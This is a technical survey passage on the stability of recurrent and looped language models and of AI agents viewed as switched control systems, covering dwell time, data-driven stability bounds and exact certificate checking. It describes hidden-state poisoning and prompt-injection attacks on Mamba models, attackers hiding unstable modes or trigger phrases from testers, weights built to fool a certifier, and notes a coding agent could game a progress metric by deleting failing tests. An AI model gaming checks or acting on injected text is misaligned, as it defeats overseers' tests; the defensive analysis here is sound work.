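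$$h_{t+1} = \bar A h_t + \bar B e + R(h_t, e),$$

where $e$ encodes the text, $\bar A$ is the *carry matrix* that determines how much of the old state remains, and $R$ contains the attention and other nonlinear layers. Earlier looped models either fixed $\bar A$ as the identity or let training choose it freely. With a free $\bar A$, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more. Parcae makes $\bar A$ diagonal and computes its entries from a formula that always gives numbers between 0 and 1.

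The constraint made training more reliable. The ordinary looped model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.0002 but diverged at 0.0004. With extra normalisation, it first failed at 0.0006. Parcae trained at every rate tested, up to 0.001. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was up to 6.3 per cent lower than that of earlier looped models.

However, the stability analysis drops $R$, and a carry below 1 does not make the whole loop contract. Buehlmaier studied this question in a simplified version of Parcae. Every path through the block passes through a normalisation layer, so the block's output has some maximum length $B$. If the carry is at most $\rho < 1$ and the run starts at zero, the length of the state never exceeds $B/(1-\rho)$, which proves that the full nonlinear loop stays bounded.

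The matrix of slopes explains why the disturbances described earlier could grow for a step before dying out. When every coordinate had the same carry, the matrix's spectral radius was below 1 at each settled state, so small disturbances eventually died out. Its Euclidean norm was above 1, however, so the update was not a contraction in that norm, and some disturbances could grow at first. The norm averaged 1.88 at a carry of 0.3 and 1.07 at 0.9. When coordinates had different carries, two of the tested combinations gave norms just below 1.

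A spectral radius below 1 means that the loop contracts in some other norm near that settled state, but the norm may suit only that state and that text. At each carry, one or two of ten random initialisations had not settled after 20,000 passes, although their states stayed bounded. At a carry of 0.9 and a width of 256, 29 per cent of the initialisations had not settled. A loop that contracts in any norm must eventually settle, so these loops either contract in no norm or contract extremely slowly. All the models were small, and their weights in these tests were random.

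### Remembering a fact without decay

Some tasks require a model to keep information indefinitely. For example, to track *parity* (whether a text has contained an odd or even number of 1s), a model has to store one bit and flip it whenever it reads a 1. If each step multiplies the distance between two runs by 0.99, then after 1,000 shared tokens the states for "odd" and "even" are 0.004 per cent of their original distance apart. New rounding errors can then be larger than the remaining difference.

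Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove a sharper result for layers whose update is a matrix plus a vector for each token. Suppose the layer represents "even" by the state $c_0$ and "odd" by $c_1$. Reading two ones in a row must return each state to itself, so if $A$ is the matrix for the two steps together,

$$A(c_0 - c_1) = c_0 - c_1 .$$

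$A$ has an eigenvalue of 1, so the layer's JSR is at least 1. An exact tracker of this kind therefore cannot be exponentially stable. Errors in the direction from $c_0$ to $c_1$ also persist unchanged, so the tracker cannot correct them.

Errors then build up until the states become unreadable. If the two states are 1 apart and each step adds an average error of 0.001 in the same direction, the error reaches half the distance between them after about 500 steps.

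Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and measured the greatest length, up to 1,000 tokens, at which accuracy was at least 90 per cent. In the harder task in the table, the model tracks the order of three objects as the tokens rearrange them. Each cell gives the result for one layer and then for two, and a dash means the model never learned the task.

| Model | Parity | Order of three objects |
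|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | – / 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 |
| tanh network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

In Liang and Song's tests, Mamba-3 scored 100 per cent on parity and Mamba-2 scored 3.91 on a rescaled accuracy measure. Models with the same two-number state but no oscillation scored just over 3, so the rotation helps. But it does not correct errors, and Mamba-3 eventually failed in the longer tests.

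Terzić and colleagues prove that their transition matrices can reproduce any automaton with $N$ states exactly, using $N$ coordinates. Exact reproduction requires factors equal to 1, but then $\varepsilon$ is zero and their bound on the state becomes infinite. Their trained model keeps the factors below 1 and still averaged 98.8 per cent on four automaton tasks, compared with 60.8 for Mamba and 35 for guessing. Shrinking every entry of the state by the same factor does not change which entry is largest, which may help the readout cope with some decay. The longest test had 256 tokens, so the result is not evidence that the memory lasts indefinitely.

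Nonlinear networks can avoid the conflict because they can contract in some parts of the state space and not in others. Consider a single unit with

$$h' = \tanh(2xh),$$

where $x$ is $-1$ when the token is a one and $1$ otherwise. The state stays between $-1$ and $1$. With $x = 1$ it settles at 0.957 or $-0.957$, depending on its starting sign, and each one flips the sign. Small errors near either value shrink to about a sixth of their size at every step, so the unit tracks parity for texts of any length. Near zero, differences double instead, and two runs with opposite signs never meet. The unit is therefore not incrementally stable.

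Requiring every pair of runs to converge would rule out this useful memory. A better guarantee for such a model is an invariant set around each remembered value. A plain token other than a one should map each set into itself, and a one should map each set into the other.

### Losing instructions inside a bounded state

Forgetting is also a security problem. In the Mamba coordinate above, the fraction of an old value that remains is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is now the sum of all later step sizes. A thousand tokens with step size 0.001 leave 37 per cent of the old value, but six tokens with step size 1 leave 0.25 per cent. The state stays within the same interval in both cases, so a monitor that checks only this bound would not detect the loss.

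Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, tested whether short hostile passages can cause such a loss. They gave models a scientific abstract, then a hostile passage, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. On their scale, 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored 0.242 without an attack and an average of 0.091 over seven hostile passages, a drop of 62 per cent. Five of the seven had a statistically significant effect. SmolLM3, a Transformer with three billion parameters, never scored below 0.983. However, Mamba's score was already low without an attack, when it answered only 61.5 per cent of the questions correctly and guessing would give 50. SmolLM3 had also been trained to follow instructions, and Le Mercier and colleagues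 knew of no comparable Mamba model of that size. The same passages had mixed effects on Mamba-2, but a targeted search found others that reduced its score to zero.

The effect on larger models depends on the task. Jamba, a model with 52 billion parameters in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers, kept its near-perfect retrieval score with the same seven passages. Its attention layers may recover what the recurrent layers lose. It did worse in a test of *prompt injection*, the use of text inside a document to take control of the model. Adding a hostile prefix raised the measured success of these attacks on Jamba from 0.490 to 0.743. For a Llama Transformer with eight billion parameters, it rose from 0.403 to 0.510, and for one with 70 billion, it fell from 0.272 to 0.165.

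One defence is to detect poisoned documents. Le Mercier and colleagues report that a classifier trained on Mamba's internal activations identified them with an F1 score of 99.3 per cent. The F1 score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. The test covered only job applications.

A guarantee that the model keeps its instructions would need a lower limit on how much of them remains in the state, as well as an upper limit on the state's size. Capping the step size is not enough, because a coordinate that loses old input slowly also takes in new input slowly. In the weighted-average version of the Mamba coordinate, with step sizes of at most 0.001, a 50-token instruction can move the state from zero by at most 4.9 per cent of $U$, and a hostile text of 48 tokens can outweigh it.

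Developers could instead set the step size to zero in some coordinates once the trusted instruction ends. Later tokens would then neither erase what is stored there nor add to it, and the bound on the state would still hold. This protects only the stored numbers. The model would still have to learn to store its instructions in those coordinates and use them when it answers.

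## Agents as switched systems

Switched-system theory can prove more about an agent that controls a physical system than about one that works through text. When a language model selects controllers, tools or goals for a robot or a power grid, engineers know the equations of the physical system (the *plant*), and each controller gives one mode. If the agent instead writes software or answers email, its loop runs through text, files and memory. Nobody has equations for the modes of such a loop, so proofs cover only the few parts of its state that follow known rules.

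### How often an agent may switch controllers

Suppose each controller stabilises the plant when it runs alone, but nobody has found a common Lyapunov function. Each mode $i$ then has its own function $V_i$, and the value can jump at a switch because the new function may be higher at the same state. The state still decays if the system stays in each mode long enough to offset the jumps. The number of steps it stays in a mode is the *dwell time*.

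Let the active function keep at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its value at each step, and let $V_j(h) \le \nu V_i(h)$ for every state and every pair of modes. After $T$ steps with $N$ switches, the value is at most $\gamma^T \nu^N$ times its starting value. This tends to zero if the average number of steps between switches exceeds

$$\frac{\ln \nu}{-\ln \gamma} .$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\nu = 4$, the threshold is $1.386/0.105 \approx 13.2$ steps. Switching every 14 steps multiplies the value by at most $4 \times 0.9^{14} = 0.915$ per cycle, which proves stability. Switching every 13 steps raises this bound to 1.017, so the proof fails.

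The usual *average dwell-time* condition allows at most $N_0 + T/\tau_a$ switches in any window of $T$ steps, where $\tau_a$ is the average dwell time. The constant $N_0$ allows a short burst of extra switches in an emergency. With $N_0 = 3$, an agent may make three extra switches in quick succession. These can raise the value by a further factor of $4^3 = 64$, but it still decays in the long run.

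In continuous time, if the functions fall at rate $c$, the threshold is $\ln\nu/c$. The functions for the two spiralling modes from the section on reachability fall at a rate of 0.4 and differ by at most a factor of 2, so the threshold is 1.73 time units. The pattern that makes the state grow violates the condition because it switches every 1.11 units.

With inputs, a short dwell time also enlarges the region the state can reach. Suppose the functions are norms, each input adds at most $b$, and every stay lasts at least $n$ steps. For a run that starts at zero, the value just before a switch never exceeds the number $r$ that solves

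$$r = \gamma^n \nu r + b\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} ,$$

and the value just after a switch never exceeds $\nu r$.

| Shortest stay, in steps | Largest value before a switch | Largest value after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | $91b$ | $363b$ |
| 20 | $17b$ | $68b$ |
| 30 | $12b$ | $46b$ |
| Very long | $10b$ | $40b$ |

An agent that barely meets the stability threshold therefore needs a region nine times as large as one that hardly ever switches.

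### Adaptation and delay use up the same margin

Agents can do more than switch. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as the authority to change parts of the control system while it runs, and distinguish five levels:

1. The agent runs a fixed controller.
2. It adapts the controller's parameters and keeps a memory.
3. It chooses among prepared controllers and tools.
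4. It rearranges how components such as estimators and planners connect.
5. It changes goals or designs new controllers.

Each level keeps the powers of the levels below it. Eslami and Yu prove that the plant stays stable if the decay rate $c$ of the Lyapunov functions exceeds the combined cost of everything the agent does. For levels 2 and 3 with a delay, the condition is

$$c > L\rho + \beta\bar\tau + \frac{\ln\nu}{\tau_a} .$$

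Here $\rho$ is the fastest rate at which the parameters change, and $L$ measures how much such changes can raise the Lyapunov functions. The total delay is at most $\bar\tau$, and $\beta$ is the penalty per second of delay. Levels 4 and 5 add similar terms for reconfiguration and changes of goal.

Their example has two modes, a two-dimensional state and the constants $c = 0.609$, $\nu = 2.2$, $L = 0.8$ and $\beta = 2.5$. Without adaptation or delay, the required dwell time is 1.30 seconds. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises it to 2.2 seconds. A delay of 0.244 seconds leaves no margin, so no dwell time is long enough. One call to a large language model can take longer than 0.244 seconds.

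Eslami and Yu simulated two cases with all three effects. No language model took part, and a simple formula adapted the parameter.

| | Slow agent | Fast agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Cost of adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Cost of delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Cost of switching | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Margin left | 0.217 | −4.662 |
| Result | converged | diverged |

Both cases lie far from the boundary between stable and unstable runs, so they hardly test where it is. To locate it, Eslami and Yu simulated many dwell times and delays. Without delay, they report a boundary of about 1.2 seconds in the text, close to the predicted 1.30, but about 1.35 in the plot's caption. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for stability, so the true boundary can be below 1.30 but not above it. If 1.35 were right, the theorem's guarantee would be false for dwell times between 1.30 and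 1.35 seconds.

Recalculating from the published matrices suggests that the close match is a coincidence. The rate 0.609 comes from an eigenvalue of one mode, so it holds only in a norm that suits that mode, but the factor 2.2, which must hold for the same norms, does not. If we leave out the delayed feedback and alternate the two modes every 1.4 seconds, which the threshold allows, the state grows by about 22 per cent per cycle.

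The simulation includes the delayed feedback. At zero delay, this feedback changes both modes and cuts the slowest decay rate to 0.102, for which the formula gives 7.7 seconds. In that system, regular alternation stops causing growth at about 1.27 seconds. The theorem is sound, but its constants have to come from Lyapunov functions checked for every mode.

The result for all five levels is also limited because it proves that the plant's state, the agent's memory and the design variables all decay to zero. An agent whose memory decays to zero has forgotten its task, and a lasting change of goal moves the point where the plant should settle. We can handle changes of goal by measuring the plant's distance to its current target instead. Suppose this distance shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step in one norm, each new goal moves the target by at most $d$, and goals change at least 20 steps apart.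 A plant that starts on target then stays within $d/(1-0.9^{20}) \approx 1.14d$ of its current target.

### Language models as slow supervisors

A common design keeps the language model out of the fast control loop. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes a model that sets goals, limits or controller settings every few seconds or minutes, while an ordinary controller with a stability proof acts every few milliseconds. The controller keeps the last settings until new ones arrive.

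This lets engineers treat the language model's faults as familiar problems in networked control. Slow inference acts as a delay, and a failed call acts as a lost message. Numerical settings are rounded because the model outputs them as tokens. A hallucination acts as a disturbance. If the settings are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and the controller's output changes by at most $L_\kappa$ per unit of error, the plant receives an extra input of at most $L_\kappa\varepsilon$. Input-to-state stability then bounds the effect on the state.

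Du and Chan assume only that errors above $\varepsilon$ are improbable, so some will still happen over a long run. If the system calls the model once a minute and each call has a 0.1 per cent chance of an error above $\varepsilon$, we should expect about 1.4 such errors a day. Du and Chan call their argument a design template, not a theorem, and say the lack of formal stability proofs is the field's central open problem.

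A stronger guarantee is possible if ordinary software checks every choice. The software accepts only controllers from a verified list and uses a timer to enforce the dwell time. The proof then needs no assumption about the language model, because the model's output is just a switching signal. The plant stays stable even if the model hallucinates or an attacker writes its instructions. The guarantee covers only stability, so the controllers may still steer the plant toward the wrong goal.

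Eslami and Yu suggest *hysteresis* instead of a timer. The agent computes a score, switches to one controller when the score reaches $k$, and switches back only when it falls to $-k$. If the score changes at a rate of at most $M$, the switches are at least $2k/M$ apart. This suits a score that depends smoothly on the plant's state. A language model's score can jump when a new message arrives, so there may be no such $M$. A timer avoids this problem but can keep a failed controller in use, so the design needs a verified fallback and must count emergency switches in $N_0$.

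### When the loop runs through text

To prove that a text loop stays safe, we would need a state, a way to measure it and a safe region, none of which is easy to define.

As in the reachability proofs, the state must include everything that carries over from one step to the next. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) defines the state as the full context window plus any persistent memory. The *harness*, the software around the model, determines which part of this state the model receives. If the agent edits a shared database or starts programs, the state must include those too.

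Researchers often measure the distance between texts with *embeddings*, vectors that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) used embeddings to follow two loops in which a language model repeatedly transformed its own last output. Both loops used an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at a temperature of 0.8, started from the same sentence about music and ran for 50 steps. One prompt told the model to make the sentence more fluent while keeping its exact meaning. The other told it to summarise the text and then negate its main idea.

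| | Rewriting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of consecutive texts | 0.82 to 0.95 | mostly 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Similarity to the first text | about 0.75 | mostly below 0.2 |
| Clusters found | 1 to 5, depending on the threshold | none |

The similarity scale has a maximum of 1 and is calibrated to human judgements. At the middle threshold, the rewriting loop formed one cluster up to step 18 and another from step 21 to the end. Tacheny concludes that the prompt determines whether a loop is contractive or exploratory, and states that the study gives no formal guarantees.

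Tacheny calls a run "contractive" if it settles in one cluster. This is a weaker property than contraction in stability theory, where runs from different starting points approach each other, which an experiment with one starting sentence cannot test. The embeddings all have length one, so every loop is bounded in that space, including the one that wanders.

The rewriting loop also changed the meaning of its text. Music connects people "across cultures and generations" in the first sentence, but "across cultures and time zones" in the last. A rule about which generations of backups to keep could change in the same way while the loop stayed inside its cluster.

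Distance between embeddings cannot guarantee anything about an agent's actions, because no known bound links the two. "Do not delete the backup" and "Do now delete the backup" are opposite instructions that differ by one letter. A translation of either sentence may lie further from it in the embedding space, even though the instruction is the same. Even if a particular embedding separated the two English sentences, a proof would need a limit on how much the agent's actions can change within a given distance, and that limit would have to hold for every possible text. Actions are also discrete, so an arbitrarily small change can switch the agent from one action to another. The agent's next action also depends on its files and memory, which the embedding of its last message does not include.

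Some parts of an agent's state, such as the length of its context, follow known rules. Suppose the harness adds at most 2,000 tokens to the context at each ordinary step. After every 20 such steps, it replaces the context with a summary truncated to at most a fifth of the context's length. The context length then follows a switched affine system with two exact modes, one for ordinary steps and one for summaries. If the context has at most $\ell$ tokens before one summary, it has at most $0.2\ell + 40{,}000$ before the next. A context that starts empty therefore never exceeds 50,000 tokens, whatever the model writes.

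Spending works the same way. If software approves a payment only when the new total stays within a limit, the set of states within that limit is invariant. In both cases, the region is defined by a quantity the harness can count and control. The proof does not cover the summary's content or whether the payments are wise.

### Hybrid models of agents

Several papers from 2026 try to describe the whole agent. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses two modes. In the first, the model adds tokens to its context. When the context enters the *switching set*, which contains the texts that end in a tool call, generation pauses and the second mode begins, in which an outside tool runs. A *jump map* then adds the tool's result to the context, and generation resumes. The paper leaves a detailed analysis of the combined system to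 later work.

Its results for generation without tools show why boundedness alone is of little use. The context has a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible contexts, and a model that always picks the most probable token must eventually repeat itself. But GPT-2 small, with about 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,024, has roughly $10^{4{,}814}$ possible contexts. The repetition could start after any number of steps up to that limit, and the theorem doesn't restrict the content of the text before or during it.

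Pakniyat also warns that distances between contexts or their embeddings do not generally measure task error. The paper instead uses an evaluator that checks each claim the model makes. If each new claim has a probability of at least $\alpha$ of being wrong, given that all earlier ones were right, the chance that the first $M$ claims are all right is at most $(1-\alpha)^M$. For $\alpha = 0.01$ and 100 claims, this bound is about 37 per cent. The result is not a safety guarantee, because it gives an upper limit on reliability rather than on the chance of error. The paper does not estimate $\alpha$ for any real model.

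Zhang and colleagues propose a Lyapunov-like function, the distance between the agent's state and the states consistent with its goal. They call a run stable if this distance never rises on average from one step to the next. Proving this for every state would give a long-run bound. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity $V$ that never rises on average reaches a level $\ell$ with probability at most $V_0/\ell$, however long the run. A distance that starts at 1 would therefore have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. But Zhang and colleagues offer the definition as a conceptual tool and do not prove that any agent meets it. A coding agent could also reduce this distance by deleting the tests that its program fails.

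Dwell-time formulas have reached software agents too. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, describes a failure that they might prevent. One agent mistakes a surge in traffic for an attack and blocks it. Another sees less traffic and shuts down servers. The first agent then readmits the traffic, which overloads the remaining servers. Goujon's remedy is a hysteresis rule under which an agent changes its decision only if the new option looks better by at least a fraction $\eta$. A 1999 result by João Hespanha and Stephen Morse gives the average dwell time this produces:

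$$\tau_a = \frac{\ln(1+\eta)}{2\lambda m} ,$$

where $m$ is the number of modes and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the supervisor forgets old measurements. With eight modes, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$ per second, the agent stays in each mode for about 12 seconds on average. To reach five minutes, a new option would have to look about 11 times as good as the current one.

The formula gives only the dwell time that the rule produces, so someone has to estimate separately the dwell time a system needs, for which there is no general formula. Goujon also objects that the result assumes a linear process with bounded noise and a particular kind of supervisor, and that no one has shown that an agent meets these assumptions. The theory also requires every mode to be stable when it runs alone, because staying longer in an unstable mode makes matters worse. Tacheny's negation loop may not meet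 this requirement, since it showed no sign of settling.

Delayed corrections can also cause oscillations. In a simple model that Goujon uses, the agents correct a fraction $q$ per second of the gap they observed $\tau$ seconds earlier. The gap dies out only if $q\tau < \pi/2$. Agents that correct 10 per cent per second must therefore react within 15.7 seconds, or the oscillations continue or grow.

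### Estimating stability from observed transitions

When the modes are unknown but linear, we can estimate a bound from data. Vuille, Berger and Jungers (2025), in *A Stochastic-Optimization-Based Adaptive-Sampling Scheme*, assume that a tester can put the system in any state and observe its next state, without knowing which mode acted. The basic method has four steps:

1. Choose $N$ starting states with random directions. Their lengths do not matter because the modes are linear.
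2. Record the state that follows each one.
3. Find the quadratic norm that makes the largest observed growth factor as small as possible. This is a semidefinite program with bisection.
4. Multiply that factor by a correction for the transitions the sample may have missed.

The result is an upper bound on the joint spectral radius (JSR) that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent.

We can work out the correction by hand for the golden-ratio pair at $a = 0.6$ if we fix the Euclidean norm in advance. Suppose each mode acts half the time and we observe 100 transitions. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of transitions had a larger growth factor than any we saw, the chance of missing them all would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{100}$, which equals 5 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.0295$. Since each mode supplies half the transitions, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most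 a fraction $\mu = 0.059$ of directions have a growth factor above the observed maximum under either mode.

Missed directions lie between directions that passed, which limits the damage. In two dimensions, the true norm is at most the observed maximum divided by $\cos(\pi\mu/2)$. The observed maximum cannot exceed 0.971, the true Euclidean norm, so the bounds are at most:

| Transitions observed | Directions possibly missed, per mode | Bound at 95% confidence |
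|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% | 1.072 |
| 50 | 12% | 0.987 |
| 100 | 5.9% | 0.975 |

Fifty transitions are therefore enough to certify stability. The confidence level holds only if the sample size is fixed in advance, because a tester who keeps adding data until the bound drops below one has more chances to be wrong.

Fitting the norm to the data requires a larger sample, because a quadratic norm in $n$ dimensions has $n(n+1)/2$ parameters. The correction also grows steeply if the fitted ellipsoid is long and thin. Vuille and colleagues reduce the correction by changing the sampling coordinates so that the ellipsoid is closer to a ball. They tested this on a five-dimensional system in which the nodes of a network adjust their values toward agreement while their connections switch among three unknown patterns.

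| Sampling method | Transitions needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Uniform directions throughout | 5,400 |
| Coordinates improved by gradient steps | 2,200 |
| Coordinates improved once | 1,600 |
| Coordinates improved repeatedly, reusing old samples | 600 |

The last method computes the final bound from fresh samples, so the guarantee holds even though no theorem shows that the method finds the best coordinates.

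*Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026) compares two ways to certify stability from noisy measurements, using another five-dimensional network problem with three modes. The *direct* approach fits a norm to the noisy transitions. The *indirect* approach uses half the data to estimate the mode matrices and the other half to bound the estimation error, then computes a norm for the estimated matrices and adds a margin for the error. With small random noise, the indirect approach certified stability at 95 per cent confidence after about 800 transitions and the direct one after about 2,200.

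The gap widened when, on average, one measurement in 250 contained very large noise. The indirect approach still certified stability because its estimation step discards the measurements that fit worst. The direct approach gave no useful bound because its norm must account for every observed transition, including the corrupted ones.

These methods suit a plant with a few measured variables, but they do not work for a text agent with embeddings as the state. A tester cannot put an agent in a state with a random embedding, consecutive steps of one run are not independent samples, and there is no reason to think the modes are linear. With 768-dimensional embeddings, the direct method would also need at least 295,296 transitions before it gave any bound.

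### When an attacker supplies the inputs

A bound on the joint spectral radius (JSR) estimated from data covers attacks that only reorder the modes the tester sampled. The 95 per cent is the probability of drawing a representative sample. If the sample is representative, the bound holds for every switching signal, including one an attacker designs.

The guarantee fails if the attacker can trigger a mode that was absent during testing. The method of Vuille and colleagues requires a known minimum probability that each mode appears in a sample. For the golden-ratio pair, 38 transitions are enough when each mode appears half the time. If that minimum is only one in a thousand, the method needs about 19,000. A hidden trigger phrase has no known minimum, so no sample size is large enough. A new tool or document can also add a mode after testing ends.

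An attacker who can influence the test data could also break the assumptions behind the proofs. The proofs require independent samples with random starting states, and the noisy version also needs a known limit on how often large errors occur. An attacker who controls the agent's inputs during testing could allow only well-behaved transitions to appear. Discarding the measurements that fit worst protects against random errors, but it could also remove the few valid measurements that reveal an unstable mode. The held-out half of the data guards against this only if it still contains transitions that reveal that mode.

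Prompt injection could also cause an agent to violate the dwell-time condition. A document containing an instruction to reconsider strategy after every sentence could make the agent switch far more often than it did in any test. The average dwell time in past runs therefore doesn't guarantee that the condition will hold in future ones. Software that the agent's inputs cannot change has to enforce the limit on switching.

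## Checking a certificate

Suppose a developer claims that a layer's state stays within the ball of radius 35 for text of any length, and supplies a matrix $P$ and a contraction rate of 0.971 as evidence. The layer's modes are the golden-ratio pair at $a = 0.6$, each input adds at most $b = 1$, and every run starts at zero. The radius formula gives $1/(1-0.971) \approx 34.5$, which is consistent with the claim. The checks below start with the quickest, because failing it can make the others unnecessary.

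### Test the inequalities in exact arithmetic

Semidefinite solvers work in floating point, so their solutions satisfy the constraints only approximately. *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules* (2026) notes that a reported bound may therefore be invalid. A tiny remaining error does not prove the bound valid, because it shows only that the answer solves a nearby problem, as Katsamaki and Rouillier (2026) explain in *Floating-point, exact and certified computation for control*.

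The remedy is to round $P$ to simple fractions and test the inequalities again without any rounding. Suppose the solver returned

$$P \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.00002 & -0.00001\\ -0.00001 & 0.99998 \end{pmatrix},$$

which rounds to the identity matrix. The first mode then contracts at a rate of 0.971 if

$$0.971^2 P - A_1^{\top} P A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.582841 & -0.36\\ -0.36 & 0.222841 \end{pmatrix}$$

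has no negative eigenvalue. For a symmetric $2\times2$ matrix, it is enough that the diagonal entries and the determinant are positive. The determinant is $0.582841 \times 0.222841 - 0.36^2 \approx 0.00028$, and its sign is certain because every number here is a finite decimal. The second mode gives the same matrix with the diagonal entries swapped, so the rate is proved.

Rounding the rate down would have broken the proof. At 0.9708, the determinant is about $-0.00003$. Always round rates and input bounds up.

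A larger symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when its *leading minors*, the determinants of its top-left blocks, are all positive. If some eigenvalue may be exactly zero, checking these is not enough, and we may need the determinants of all blocks symmetric about the diagonal. *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026) verified its matrices this way. A matrix with 16 rows then requires 65,535 determinants instead of 16. Solving for a slightly lower rate than the one to be proved therefore helps, because it leaves room for rounding.

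Checking a polynomial Lyapunov function takes an extra step because its matrix $Q$ must reproduce a given polynomial exactly, and rounding breaks the match. *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) describes rounding $Q$ and then projecting it back onto the set of matrices that match. The projected matrix has no negative eigenvalues if rounding moves $Q$ by less than $\sqrt{\lambda^2 - \delta^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix and $\delta$ is that matrix's distance from the set. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) recommends rounding to simple fractions, testing them exactly, and trying finer ones until the test succeeds.

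Exact fractions can become very long. Interval arithmetic instead replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, and determines a sign only when the range excludes zero. Katsamaki and Rouillier tested both on a continuous-time stability question that depends on ten signs. Ordinary double precision gave a false result of instability. Interval arithmetic with the same 53 bits of precision determined four of the signs, and with 212 bits it determined all ten. Intervals are also the natural choice for Mamba, because its decay factors $e^{-ad}$ generally cannot be written as exact fractions.

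The test must use the weights stored in the deployed model. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 0.6 rounds to 0.6015625. This raises the joint spectral radius (JSR) to 0.9733, so the certificate for 0.971 is false for the rounded layer.

These checks are quick because the certificate is quadratic. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a Lyapunov function represented by a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so it may take exponential time.

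### Count rounding as an extra input

A running model rounds its state every time it stores it. The state it carries therefore follows

$$h_t = A_{\sigma(t)} h_{t-1} + u_t + \varepsilon_t ,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the rounding error. If the error never exceeds $e$, it acts like an additional input, and the radius becomes

$$\frac{b+e}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1+e}{0.029} \approx 34.5 + 34e .$$

The developer's claim of 35 therefore tolerates an error of at most 0.015 per step.

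In floating-point formats, the error grows with the number being rounded. The standard model, which Murray (2026) uses in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, limits it to a fraction $u = 2^{-p}$ of the number, where $p$ is the number of significant bits. Decoding software usually computes in 32-bit precision and rounds further only when it stores the state, according to Khilar (2026) in *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches*. If we count only this storage error, a state of length $r$ has a next length of at most $(1+u)(\gamma r + b)$, so the ball is invariant when

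$$r \ge \frac{(1+u)\,b}{1-(1+u)\gamma} .$$

| Format of the stored state | $u$ | Invariant radius |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 0.00000006 | 34.5 |
| float16 | 0.0005 | 35.1 |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 39.8 |
| 8-bit float with 4 significant bits | 0.0625 | none |

With float16, the radius in the proof is slightly above the limit of 35. Certifying a rate of 0.9709 instead of 0.971 lowers the radius to 34.95, which is enough. In the 8-bit format, rounding can enlarge the state by more than the layer shrinks it, so the proof fails completely.

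The table assumes that no number becomes too large or too small for its format. Murray's theory includes separate conditions to rule out overflow. If we use another norm, we also have to convert the error in each entry into that norm.

Integer formats round to a fixed grid, which causes the largest errors in slow coordinates. Suppose a coordinate starts at zero, keeps 99 per cent of its value and receives 0.4 grid steps at every token. Its true value climbs towards 40 steps, but the stored value stays at zero if the software rounds to the nearest grid point. The worst-case error is $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$ steps, and an 8-bit format has only 127 steps on each side of zero. For a coordinate that keeps 99.9 per cent, the worst case is 500 steps, which makes the bound useless. In the five models Khilar measured, 13 to 23 per cent of the state entries kept at least 99 per cent of their value per step,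 and up to 5 per cent kept at least 99.9 per cent.

*Stochastic rounding* rounds up or down at random so that the average is correct. Its worst error is twice that of rounding to nearest, so rounding to nearest gives a better worst-case certificate, but stochastic rounding often works better over long runs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (Chandiramani, Blakeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that storing the Mamba state in float16 made an NVIDIA model's answers on a coding benchmark up to 40 per cent longer, with similar accuracy. Stochastic rounding almost entirely removed this effect, which a bound on the state would not have revealed.

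Rounding the state less often also lowers the error bound. *ReplaySSM* (2026) stores recent inputs and rounds the state once per window of tokens. With a window of 16, the accumulated error just after rounding is at most $e/(1-0.971^{16}) \approx 2.7e$ instead of $34e$.

These error bounds assume that the two runs follow the same sequence of modes. Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, where they hold keys, values and gates fixed. In a full model, a rounding error can change the next token, and the two runs then follow different modes. The invariant radius remains valid because it covers every sequence of modes.

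Whoever supplies the weights can also exploit rounding. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an image classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. A formally verified certifier that assumed exact arithmetic still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, a search found a permitted change to the image that made the real network give a different answer. A recurrent layer could hide large cancelling terms in the same way, so $e$ must be computed from the largest numbers inside the update, not just from the size of its result.

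### Combine the layers

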